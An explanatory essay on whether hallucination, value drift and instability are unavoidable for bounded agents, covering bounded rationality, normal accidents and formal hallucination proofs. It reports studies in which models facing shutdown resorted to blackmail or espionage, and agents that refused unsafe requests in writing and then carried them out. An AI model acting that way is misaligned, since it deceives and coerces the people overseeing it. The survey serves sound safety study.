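# Are hallucination, value drift and instability inherent to finite intelligence?

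## What it means to call an AI failure inherent

Every person and machine works with limited data, memory, time and computation. An agent under such limits is a bounded agent, or a finite intelligence. Some researchers who study AI safety and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that could do the whole range of human intellectual work) think these limits make certain failures impossible for any bounded agent to avoid entirely. Others trace the same failures to training choices, grading rules and engineering faults, all of which a developer could change. Engineers can repair a fault, but to manage a failure they can't eliminate, they need checks, backups and restrictions on what the system may do.

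A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked for the title of an obscure chemist's doctoral thesis may supply a convincing title, year and university for a thesis that doesn't exist. Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its instructed goal during a run. Value drift is a lasting change in what a system tends to pursue, caused by further training or self-modification. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a failure related to goal drift, in which agents refuse an unsafe request in writing, then scout the target and carry out the request. Instability is behaviour that varies across repeats, small changes of input or the length of a task, as when a model gives different answers to the same question about a drug dose.

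Researchers mostly argue about these failures separately and do not always use the same terms. Yu and colleagues, for example, use "operational hallucination" for agents that get stuck repeating the same tool call. The fault lies in the agent's record of its progress, and the agent need not state anything false. Anyone defending the claim that all of these failures are inherent to finite intelligence has to combine arguments from several literatures.

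Much of the evidence comes from language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text so far, called the context. The program adds that token to the context and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) uses g(x) for the token predicted from the context x and g([x, g(x)]) for the token after it. Whatever the model has already produced, including mistakes, therefore becomes input for the next step. Many systems pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions better match the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Developers then often adjust the model again with reinforcement learning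 from human feedback, which rewards whole answers according to how people judge them. Next-token prediction does not in itself involve checking whether a sentence is true.

### Bounded rationality and insufficient knowledge

The idea that a theory of an agent's behaviour should include the agent's limits goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality". Classical economics assumed that agents know every available option, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank all the outcomes on one consistent scale. Real agents cannot meet this standard even in chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats Simon's point that calculating the best move exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

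In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described how real choosers instead search for options one after another and stop at the first that meets their aspiration level. He called this satisficing. A driver satisfices by taking the first parking space within two streets of home. The aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

Simon also described something that looks a lot like goal drift. In 1934 and 1935 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much an extra dollar for either would contribute to the shared aims, so each side judged spending by a more immediate goal that it could observe. One side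 wanted a green place in a grey city, while the other wanted a place where children play under guidance. Simon called this subgoal identification and thought it occurred everywhere.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Bounded rationality implies that an agent will often miss the best possible choice, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do instead. A satisficer can settle for a mediocre answer, or give no answer, without making one up.

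The computer scientist Pei Wang went further in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and put the limits into the definition of intelligence, which he describes as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it meets. In his terms, knowledge is sufficient for a problem when the system has a perfect procedure for solving it, and resources are sufficient when the system has enough time and memory to run that procedure. Wang's intelligent system is finite. It works in real time, so tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts what the tasks can be about.

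Wang differs from Simon on openness. An agent that is only bounded can avoid failure by accepting only the tasks it can do, a strategy Wang notes and excludes. Wang infers from openness that no prediction is safe, however well past experience supports it, because the future may not resemble the past. Under time pressure, the system must also leave out possibilities it has reason to think relevant, and may miss a better solution among them. Its beliefs may contradict one another. When a task comes up twice, the system may take a different path to a different result because its memory has changed in between.

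Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* extends the argument to goals. An intelligent system breaks a large goal into subgoals, but lacks the resources to keep track of which goal each one served. A subgoal can therefore persist after it stops serving the original goal, or even interfere with that goal. Wang calls this goal alienation and considers it inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He also attributes to it much that people admire, such as art and music enjoyed for their own sake. Bowen Xu, who works in Wang's department at Temple University, covers the remaining part of the joint claim by treating hallucination as a by-product of generalising beyond past experience. Together, these writings are about as close as the literature comes to making that claim.

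Part of the inevitability, though, comes from Wang's definition of intelligence. Wang denies that a sorting program is intelligent, and grants that in a fairly static environment a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent system. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also points out that "adaptation" in the definition refers to effort, not success, so a system can count as intelligent whether it fails often or hardly ever. Other researchers define intelligence without mentioning limits. An engineer who needs invoices processed without invented figures does not need a system that meets Wang's definition.

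### Three meanings of "inherent"

In the strongest sense, calling a failure "inherent" means that someone has proved it occurs in every bounded agent. Theorems of roughly this kind exist. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen results that bear on AI, sorted them by mechanism and marked which ones have proofs. Some of the proofs require strong conditions, and by their account one on the uncontrollability of AI holds only under degenerate conditions. They also conclude that the results about the limits of deduction, which descend from Gödel and Turing, rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security. A 99.9999 per cent guarantee could still be consistent with all of those results.

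More often, "inherent" means that a failure is unavoidable for a given architecture, dataset or task. A model with no access to the news can report yesterday's election result only by luck, but a search tool would let it look the result up. No predictor that has to call fair coin tosses will be right more than half the time on average, but one allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid errors entirely. Much of the dispute is about this kind of abstention. Xu accepts that abstaining could prevent many supposedly inevitable wrong answers, and objects only to treating it as a general cure, because a machine that has learned that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x ought to work out 1\*2 rather than decline because the answer is missing from its records. The errors Xu considers inevitable therefore depend on the task as much as on the agent, since they arise when an agent must go beyond its records in a world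 that may change.

The weakest meaning of "inherent" is that present training produces the failure by default. Such a failure may appear in every current model because all of them share the methods that produce it. Xu places in this category hallucinations that contradict a fact in the model's own training data. Since the training data are finite, developers can in principle correct every such error. Calling a failure "structural" can also wrongly suggest that it cannot be fixed. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls runaway spending and hijacked behaviour in AI agents symptoms of structural gaps, but describes how computer scientists might close those gaps with budgets that an agent must reason about and contracts that state what it may do.

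### Whether a failure must happen, and how often

Even a proved failure may be rare. An existence claim is the claim that at least some failures must occur: for every agent in some class, there is an input on which it fails. A rate claim is the claim that they must occur at least so often on the inputs that matter. In symbols, for every agent A in the class,

Pr[A fails on x] ≥ ε, with x drawn from D,

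where D is the distribution of inputs the agent will actually meet and ε is a stated number above zero.

The mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate is an existence claim, meaning it establishes only that some wrong answers will occur. It would hold equally for a system that inevitably gets one answer in a billion wrong and for one that gets one in ten wrong. A person who asks a hundred questions a day would get ten wrong answers a day from the worse system, but would wait about 27,000 years, on average, for one from the better system. A developer cannot tell from the proof alone which of the two systems they have.

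A rate claim applies to a real system only to the extent that D, the distribution of problems it assumes, matches the problems the system faces. The No Free Lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy treat as the basis for many limits on learning, show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Real problems are not distributed that way. When problems share some structure, one algorithm can outperform another, and the theorems set no minimum error rate for a model that answers questions about, say, English contract law.

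Claims that a failing input exists matter most when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who can find the one failing input in a billion can use it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. For this reason, Brcic and Yampolskiy tie safety to worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary.

### "Accident" and "structural risk" in the safety literature

In a debate about finite intelligence, the natural opposite of an inherent failure is an accident, meaning a failure due to a particular design, dataset, incentive or fault that could have been otherwise. AI safety researchers have long used "accident" differently, to distinguish unintended harm from harm that someone intends. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*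 (2026) uses the word the same way, and adds that a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still cause an accident.

Only some accidents in this sense result from an agent being finite. Amodei and colleagues include harm from too little training data or from a model not expressive enough for its task, which are limits that make an agent bounded. They also include harm from a wrongly specified objective, which can occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision, a failure that more memory and computation would not prevent.

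"Structural risk" has even less to do with the structure of a mind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the term for risk that arises from the setting in which people build and use a technology and would stay much the same if any one person behaved differently. They discuss the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Early commentators blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

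Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) follows the same usage, reserving "structural risks" for harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Shah and colleagues separately class harm that an AI system causes without knowing it, such as burning out a power line that was due for maintenance, as "mistakes". A harmful hallucination would normally be a mistake too, unless the model in some sense "knew" that its answer was false, in which case they would class it as misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to reduce mistakes drastically through more capable systems, staged release, automatic checks on actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They don't claim that mistakes can fall to zero, and they leave goal drift for future work.

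### Questions for each case

Because the vocabulary settles so little, anyone assessing a claim that a failure is inherent has to ask what its author assumed about the agent and its task, what the author showed and how, how often the failure must then occur, and what an engineer should do about it.

Wang's goal alienation is a fair test case. It assumes a system with too few resources to remember why it adopted each subgoal, and too little knowledge to be sure where a subgoal will lead. Wang supports the claim with an argument and human examples, but offers no theorem or measurement and does not say how often it happens. When extracts from Wang's paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) appeared on an internet forum, one reader asked whether Wang meant that every practical method of deriving goals must produce inconsistent ones, or that inconsistency was desirable. Even so, Wang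 advises engineers to keep dangerous goals from becoming dominant instead of trying to stop them from forming, and to pay as much attention to what the system experiences as to the goals it starts with.

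## Position papers that expect AGI to fail as people do

Wang derived goal alienation from limited knowledge and resources, while other writers begin with people and animals, the only general intelligences known so far. In *Bounded Alignment*, the computer engineer Ali Minai (2025) argued that nobody can, even in principle, build a powerful AGI that is completely aligned, with goals and behaviour that always fit human norms and preferences. Minai thinks people should expect about as much of an AGI as they expect of one another.

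### Minai's premises

Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment creatively, on its own behalf, in almost all situations, including very unfamiliar ones. The agent may also serve a user. Because its world keeps changing, it must keep learning for as long as it operates. Minai lists thirteen attributes such an agent needs, including autonomy, self-motivation, imagination and lifelong learning. He thinks even a robot waiter would need them all, because a waiter with fewer would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions.

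The same attributes give the agent the capacity to do harm. An agent that can invent a plan nobody has thought of can also invent a deceptive one. Minai therefore expects a trade-off between usefulness and safety attributes such as obedience, honesty and transparency. Lifelong learning adds value drift, since new experience can dilute the agent's "factory settings" for good behaviour, or the agent may discard them deliberately. (The argument that capable agents protect their goals predicts the opposite.)

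Minai's third premise is that the agent and its environment are both complex dynamical systems, with many parts that affect one another and change over time. Suppose a robot in a nursing home makes a remark that upsets a resident. The resident's reaction changes what the robot learns, so the next day the robot is slightly different and the resident distrusts it. Minai infers that designers can't anticipate every situation or predict whether the agent's behaviour will be acceptable. People also disagree about what is acceptable. On this view, a universally aligned and trustworthy AGI is no more realistic than a universally aligned and trustworthy person.

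The point about disagreement is probably the most secure, but it has little to do with finite intelligence. An agent with unlimited memory and time still couldn't satisfy two people who want opposite things. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that human values do not define a single fixed target, and applies this to AI without assuming that anyone will build AGI.

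The other premises don't show that a failure must happen. A surgeon has the capacity to kill every patient but may never do so. Unpredictable behaviour can also stay within limits. Nobody can predict which move a strong chess program will choose, but the move will be legal if the software accepts only legal moves. Minai could answer that acceptable conduct in a nursing home has no rulebook like that of chess. That is fair, but the problem then becomes what designers can specify and foresee. Minai expects the AGI itself to have vast computational resources and to out-think people, so this argument depends mostly on the limits of human intelligence.

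In place of perfect alignment, Minai proposes "bounded alignment", by analogy with Simon's bounded rationality. The agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" whom it affects. The standard is the conduct of well-behaved people and trained animals. To measure it, an evaluator would need two numbers, δ and η, such that for all but a fraction η of the people affected,

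Pr[the agent's behaviour is unacceptable to that person] ≤ δ.

Minai sets neither number, and leaves open how researchers should define and analyse alignment in minds very different from ours. The choice of δ matters in practice, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day still takes ten unacceptable ones if 99.9 per cent are acceptable.

### Failures learned from human conduct

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also deny that alignment failure is an accident. They start from simulations in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave language models conflicting goals or threatened to shut them down. Many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Sornette and colleagues think it is wrong to call this a malfunction, because the models had learned from a written record in which people often behave this way.

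Sornette and colleagues base their explanation on a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted human relationships into four kinds: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, matching like for like, and exchange at a price. Blackmail combines the second and fourth, because the blackmailer imposes terms as an authority can and sells silence as a trader would. They place blackmail on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties, all of which appear in the text models learn from. Most human writing is cooperative, so models are usually cooperative too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback strengthens that tendency but doesn't erase the coercive patterns, which can return when a model has leverage over someone and few other options.

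This is a claim about data. A model with unlimited memory trained on the same text would presumably learn the coercive patterns at least as well, while a tiny model trained only on chess games would not learn to blackmail. The failure is therefore inherent only given a particular dataset. The obvious remedy is to filter the data, but Sornette and colleagues expect this to produce brittle models, unprepared for situations that call for judgement. They accept that the behaviour can be suppressed in principle, but think the suppression will be fragile under pressure. They offer no experiment comparing filtered and unfiltered models, so it remains unclear how fragile it would be.

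Wang treats scarce resources as a source of inconsistency, whereas Sornette and colleagues argue that scarcity limits the damage inconsistency does. In their account, for most of history people thought slowly, information travelled slowly and technology had limited power, so the damage from inconsistent decisions tended to stay local and partly reversible. AGI, they argue, would remove those limits. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms that interacted within milliseconds caused extreme swings in share prices. Both claims could be right, but evidence for one does not support the other.

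### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow takes a middle position in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argues that certain accidents are inevitable because of how a system fits together, specifically its interactive complexity and tight coupling, and not because of any one component or operator. In an interactively complex system, failures in different parts can combine in ways the designers never considered. In a tightly coupled system, processes move fast and operators can't easily stop them or isolate the failed part.

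The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, described in *Book Review*, a review for a university course. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked the water, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. A relief valve then opened and stuck. The control panel showed only that the valve had been instructed to close, so the valve appeared shut while coolant drained through it for 140 minutes. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

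Perrow described the term "normal" as "not a statement of frequency", adding that it is normal for us to die, though we do it only once (quoted in the reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, 2022). The theory therefore claims that normal accidents occur in a certain class of systems, without specifying how often. Engineers can sometimes move a system out of that class. Perrow thought that better organisation and technical fixes had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Adding safeguards is less dependable, because each one adds complexity and may create a new kind of accident.

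Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied normal accident theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They judged the models of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few products fed one model's output into another. They expected tighter coupling to follow, for instance if a carmaker connected a language model to a car's brakes and steering, and concluded that a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar danger among language models that exchange messages. Once one agent absorbs an error, later exchanges can copy and amplify it, even if every model is aligned on its own.

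After a run of technology outages in November 2026, Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, extended Perrow's warning to AI agents in the Hindustan Times' *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils of creating a world*. In an early report, Microsoft attributed its outage to a software bug, extra traffic after a network change and too few working servers. Venkatesan thought any one of these would probably have been manageable alone. The outage illustrates Perrow's mechanism well, but it isn't evidence about AI, because Microsoft said AI had not caused it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

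Perrow did not regard every disaster as normal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the 1999 edition of his book attributed the Bhopal, Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters to serious managerial failures that were not inevitable. Bianchi and colleagues nevertheless cite Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that in many famous disasters people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. They still think that engineers and managers can reduce such risks but not remove them.

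*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites studies, begun partly in reaction to Perrow, of how some organisations run hazardous technology without accidents. If management makes that much difference, complexity and coupling alone can't determine how often a system fails.

### The argument from human fallibility

Minai's comparison with people is somewhat persuasive. Societies spend years raising each child and enforce the lessons with laws and punishments, yet adults still lie and steal. If a general intelligence could behave perfectly, we might expect to find a person who does.

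But all the examples are animals with evolved brains, and some human misconduct comes from hunger, fear or exhaustion, which a machine need not have. Minai also stresses how alien an AGI could be, with no kinship ties and no ageing on an animal's timescale. The more alien it is, the less we can infer about it, good or bad, from the human record. Minai insists that any AGI would still need some of the drives animals have, such as self-preservation, but this follows largely from defining general intelligence as something an agent exercises on its own behalf. Someone who wants a useful machine need not adopt that definition, or Wang's.

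People are also unusually hard to make reliable. Nobody can put a thousand copies of a nurse through the same night shift to see how many make a mistake, or restore the nurse to an earlier state. A developer can do both with software, and can also have the copies vote. If three copies each err one time in ten, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Juries and second medical opinions are rough human versions of this. Voting doesn't help when every copy has the same false belief or bad goal, but researchers can look for such shared faults by examining a model's internal workings, which they can record far more fully than those of a brain.

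Minai's best reply would be that these advantages belong only to a system that stays the same. Minai accepts that AGI minds will be easy to replicate, but if each copy keeps learning in a different place, the copies will diverge and last month's test results will no longer apply to them. Inspection gives only indirect and incomplete information about alignment, and Minai expects it to become infeasible in very large models that never stop learning.

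This reply works against anyone who would test an agent once and then release it for good, but less well against a developer who freezes the agent's parameters between updates, tests each update and restores an earlier version when something goes wrong. Minai would say that a frozen agent can't cope with a changing world. That may be true in some settings, but the disagreement is then about how much usefulness a developer must give up for control, which may differ between a warehouse and a battlefield.

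Even if the reply fully succeeds, it doesn't establish a failure rate. Neither does "as fallible as a person", because people's failure rates depend on their working conditions. A lone driver at the end of a double shift is more likely to make a mistake than a rested two-pilot crew with a checklist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists the limits of bounded-rational decision-making among its open research questions.

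### Tolerance, limits and redesign

Minai would build agents that people can understand and that can understand people, give them permanent features that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous, and teach them values in stages from the start, before their habits set. Minai considers constant human control infeasible with millions of independent agents, and kill switches "both counterproductive and futile". Minai therefore asks for a good deal of tolerance, as Xu does in the case of hallucination.

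Writers who draw on Perrow are more willing to restrict what AI may do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's suggestion, from his work on normal AI accidents, that policymakers limit AI's role in important social functions and restrict its autonomy or speed. Sornette and colleagues want compulsory delays and several stages of approval before AI-driven decisions with irreversible effects, and boundaries that stop a failure in one domain from spreading to others. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues fear that companies that build AI will come to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. They recommend outside investigators who publish their findings, and anonymous, no-fault incident reports like those in aviation.

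Some human oversight is close to worthless. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling between a car and its language model by having the user confirm each operation on a screen. The radiation machine Therac-25 had such a step in the 1980s. According to a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading*, the machine halted so often with unexplained errors that operators learned to press a key and carry on, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

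Someone who doubts that failure is inherent could adopt most of these controls and still reject Minai's premise that a useful agent needs all thirteen attributes. The sceptic's robot waiter would carry plates along routes its makers had tested, learn nothing new during a shift, and fetch a person when a customer asked about allergies. Its makers would track its mistakes per thousand meals and give it more tasks only when the rate was low enough.

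## The proof that every language model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a mathematical proof, whereas Minai argued from human conduct and Perrow from how plants and aircraft fail. (This is Ziwei Xu, not the Bowen Xu of the open-world argument.) The proof holds for any model design, training method and amount of training data. It is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests.

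### The formal world

Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world", where they can define a factual error without an agreed theory of what sentences mean. They list all finite strings of characters as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and treat each string as a possible question. A function f, the ground truth, gives each question s exactly one correct answer, f(s). This function is computable, which means some program can work out f(s) for any s in finite time.

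A model h is also a computable function from strings to strings. It learns from pairs of questions and correct answers, and hᵢ stands for the model after i pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i, there is at least one question s for which

hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

The proof counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, even an implausible one, so a misspelt name, a wrong sum and an invented doctoral thesis are all the same failure. To avoid hallucination, a model must reach a stage in training at which it answers infinitely many questions without a single error. The other assumptions favour the model, since training can use any finite number of examples and take any finite time.

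### The diagonal argument

The proof adapts Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with models that a program could list one by one. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say this covers all existing language models. Each model at each stage of its training has its own place in the list.

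The next step is a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Here is a small one, with numbers as answers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The correct answer to each question is one more than the answer on the diagonal. Model 0 answers 4 to question 0, so the correct answer is 5. Model 1 answers 2 to question 1, so the correct answer is 3. Model 2 gets question 0 right but answers 6 to question 2, where the correct answer is 7. The same rule applies to an endless list of models, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The correct answers are computable, because a program can find the answer to question k by running model k on it and adding one.

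The order of the list keeps this from being circular, even though the models learn from the truth and the truth depends on the models. The model in row k has seen at most k question-and-answer pairs, all of which the rule fixed before reaching that row.

Because one wrong answer per model might seem negligible, Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction so that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. They make the correct answer to question k differ from the answers of models 0 to k. In the small table, taking the highest of those answers and adding one gives 5, 8 and 10. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, model 1 on every question from question 1 onwards, and so on.

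The argument also works for a list of just one model. So for any computable model, however slow or powerful, there is a computable truth on which it hallucinates infinitely often.

It follows that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations. If a developer makes the model review each answer before giving it, or has five models vote, the whole system is still one computable function from questions to answers, so it can have a row in the table like any other model. Step-by-step reasoning and larger models may reduce errors, but there will still be some ground truth on which they hallucinate.

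### Choosing the truth after the model

The proof starts with a given model and then constructs a ground truth that the model gets wrong. This shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not that every model errs in ours.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model learns how a set of items is ranked, such as films from worst to best, and then has to say which of two new films ranks higher. Whichever it picks, the proof defines the correct ranking so that the other one is higher. Bowen Xu compares this setup to a tester who asks for 1+1, rejects 2 because the answer is "3", and changes the answer to 4 once the model has learned 3. No model can succeed under these rules, but real facts, such as the boiling point of water, don't change in response to a model's answer.

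Xu and colleagues say their result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. That would be enough if people wanted a model that could learn every computable function, but they mostly want correct answers about one world. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any list of these functions that a program can generate, some model can learn any one of them from a finite number of examples. The model can answer according to the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far, and move down the list whenever a new example rules it out.

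The formal definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it happens to be the correct answer. Yet Xu and colleagues accept that a model may decline any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their result applies to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. How often real models decline depends partly on how developers grade them.

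Xu and colleagues also ran tests between December 2023 and May 2024, asking models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. GPT-4 listed all 64 strings of six letters but failed at seven, where there are 128. The researchers present this as consistent with their theory, because the list doubles with each extra letter and no model with polynomial running time can list every string once the strings are long enough. But 128 strings of seven letters come to only 896 characters, far below any such limit, so the theory doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed there.

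### Making errors rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and even extend it. They construct a single truth that defeats every computable model at once, though no program can compute that truth. Their objection is that counting wrong answers is the wrong measure. Let μ be the distribution of questions that people ask, and let F(s) be the set of acceptable answers to question s, so that several wordings can all be right. The hallucination probability of a model h is then

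HP(h) = Pr[h(s) is not in F(s)], with s drawn from μ.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method exists which can push this probability below any target above zero, with as much confidence as the developer wants, under these assumptions:

- The training questions are independent draws from μ, the same distribution as the questions the model will later face.
- Every question has at least one acceptable answer, and every answer in the training data is acceptable.
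- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs some guarantee about how rare long questions are.

They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and the truth need not be computable.

This is compatible with infinitely many errors, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If you toss a fair coin until it lands tails, the number of heads can take infinitely many values of 20 or more, but those values have a combined probability of less than one in a million. Likewise, a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that people almost never ask.

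The proof relies on a training method that nobody would use, which Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question with its answer, and returns an empty string if a question isn't stored. With enough data, it stores nearly all the questions people are likely to ask, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters.

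A cleverer method can't avoid this either without further assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues show that if there is too little training data for the number of possible questions, then for any method there is a set of correct answers and a distribution of questions for which the expected hallucination probability is at least one half. This result is about how often bounded agents hallucinate, but it again depends on answers and questions chosen to make the method fail. Real questions have structure, so a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store every sum.

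Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, they are caused by the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal proof. They are right that the proof isn't the cause. But problems caused by the data can't necessarily be fixed, because some of the missing data may be impossible to collect.

### Errors in an open world

Bowen Xu also rejects the diagonal proof as an account of hallucination. Real models accept and produce text of limited length, so the number of possible questions is finite, and with enough data and resources a model could in theory memorise every answer. This defeats the claim of infinitely many errors but has little practical value. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and an agent that could memorise an answer to each would hardly count as bounded.

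Bowen Xu's other objections concern what should count as an error. A question can have many good answers, and "I don't know" should not count as a false one. Nor is outdated knowledge a hallucination, such as believing that China's capital is still Chang'an. That leaves two kinds of hallucination:

- A Type I hallucination is a false memory. The model contradicts a fact in its training data, and developers can in principle correct it.
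- A Type II hallucination is a false generalisation. The training data don't contain the answer, several ways of extending them seem possible, and the model picks one that turns out to be wrong.

A model makes a Type I error if it has read that a novelist was born in Leeds but answers "York". It makes a Type II error if it has read only about the novelist's books and infers York from their settings. Bowen Xu considers Type II errors inevitable in an open world of the kind Wang describes. The classic illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is one day slaughtered instead.

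Even if no generalisation is guaranteed, it does not follow that some generalisation must fail. A person who crosses the road without a guarantee of safety may still cross safely every time. To show that errors are inevitable, the argument also needs a premise about how often new questions arise and how likely an error is on each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of error on every new question, independently. Its chance of answering 100,000 of them without an error is about one in 22,000, and this chance approaches zero as the number of questions grows. But if the model improves as it learns, so that its chance of error on the kth question is 1/k², starting from k = 2, its chance of never making an error over infinitely many questions is one half. Bowen Xu gives no reason to think that real systems are closer to the first case than to the second, although a world that keeps changing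 would make the second hard to achieve.

Bowen Xu also considers adding a detector, a second model trained to catch false answers. The detector has to generalise from its own training data, so it too will sometimes be wrong. This is a good argument that a detector can't eliminate errors, but it can still reduce them. If the first model is wrong once in 100 answers and the detector misses one in 20 of those errors, one false answer in 2,000 gets through, though the detector also rejects some correct answers. Some checks don't involve learning at all. For example, a program can check a claimed factorisation of a number by multiplying the factors.

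### Fixed computation per token

A different argument starts from limited computation. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, point out that a transformer, the design behind most language models, does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length. That amount is roughly proportional to N²d for an input of N tokens, each represented as a list of d numbers. A small Llama model they measured performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

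Sikka and Sikka then argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that takes more steps than this. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that a computer can solve more problems if it has sufficiently more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate on a task that takes n³ steps or more, and that a second model generally can't check the first one's work.

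The theorem proves that problems exist beyond any fixed limit, but not that the paper's examples are among them. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found a faster one in 1969. The two matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so by Sikka and Sikka's own formula a single pass through the model involves at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³. Checking a claimed product is even easier than computing it. With a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, each random test takes about n² steps, and ten tests will miss a wrong product less than once in 1,000 times.

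Another of the paper's examples is checking whether a salesperson's route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other route would mean examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs only around 400 million steps, far fewer than the Llama model uses for 17 tokens. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so enough cities will exceed any fixed limit on computation, but that takes more cities than the example implies.

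Reasoning models can also do more computation by writing long working notes before they answer, since each token adds another round of arithmetic. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each round is still limited in the same way. But a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, also does a small fixed amount of work at each step, and it can run any program. Their better reason is that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many tasks. For instance, moving a tower of n discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

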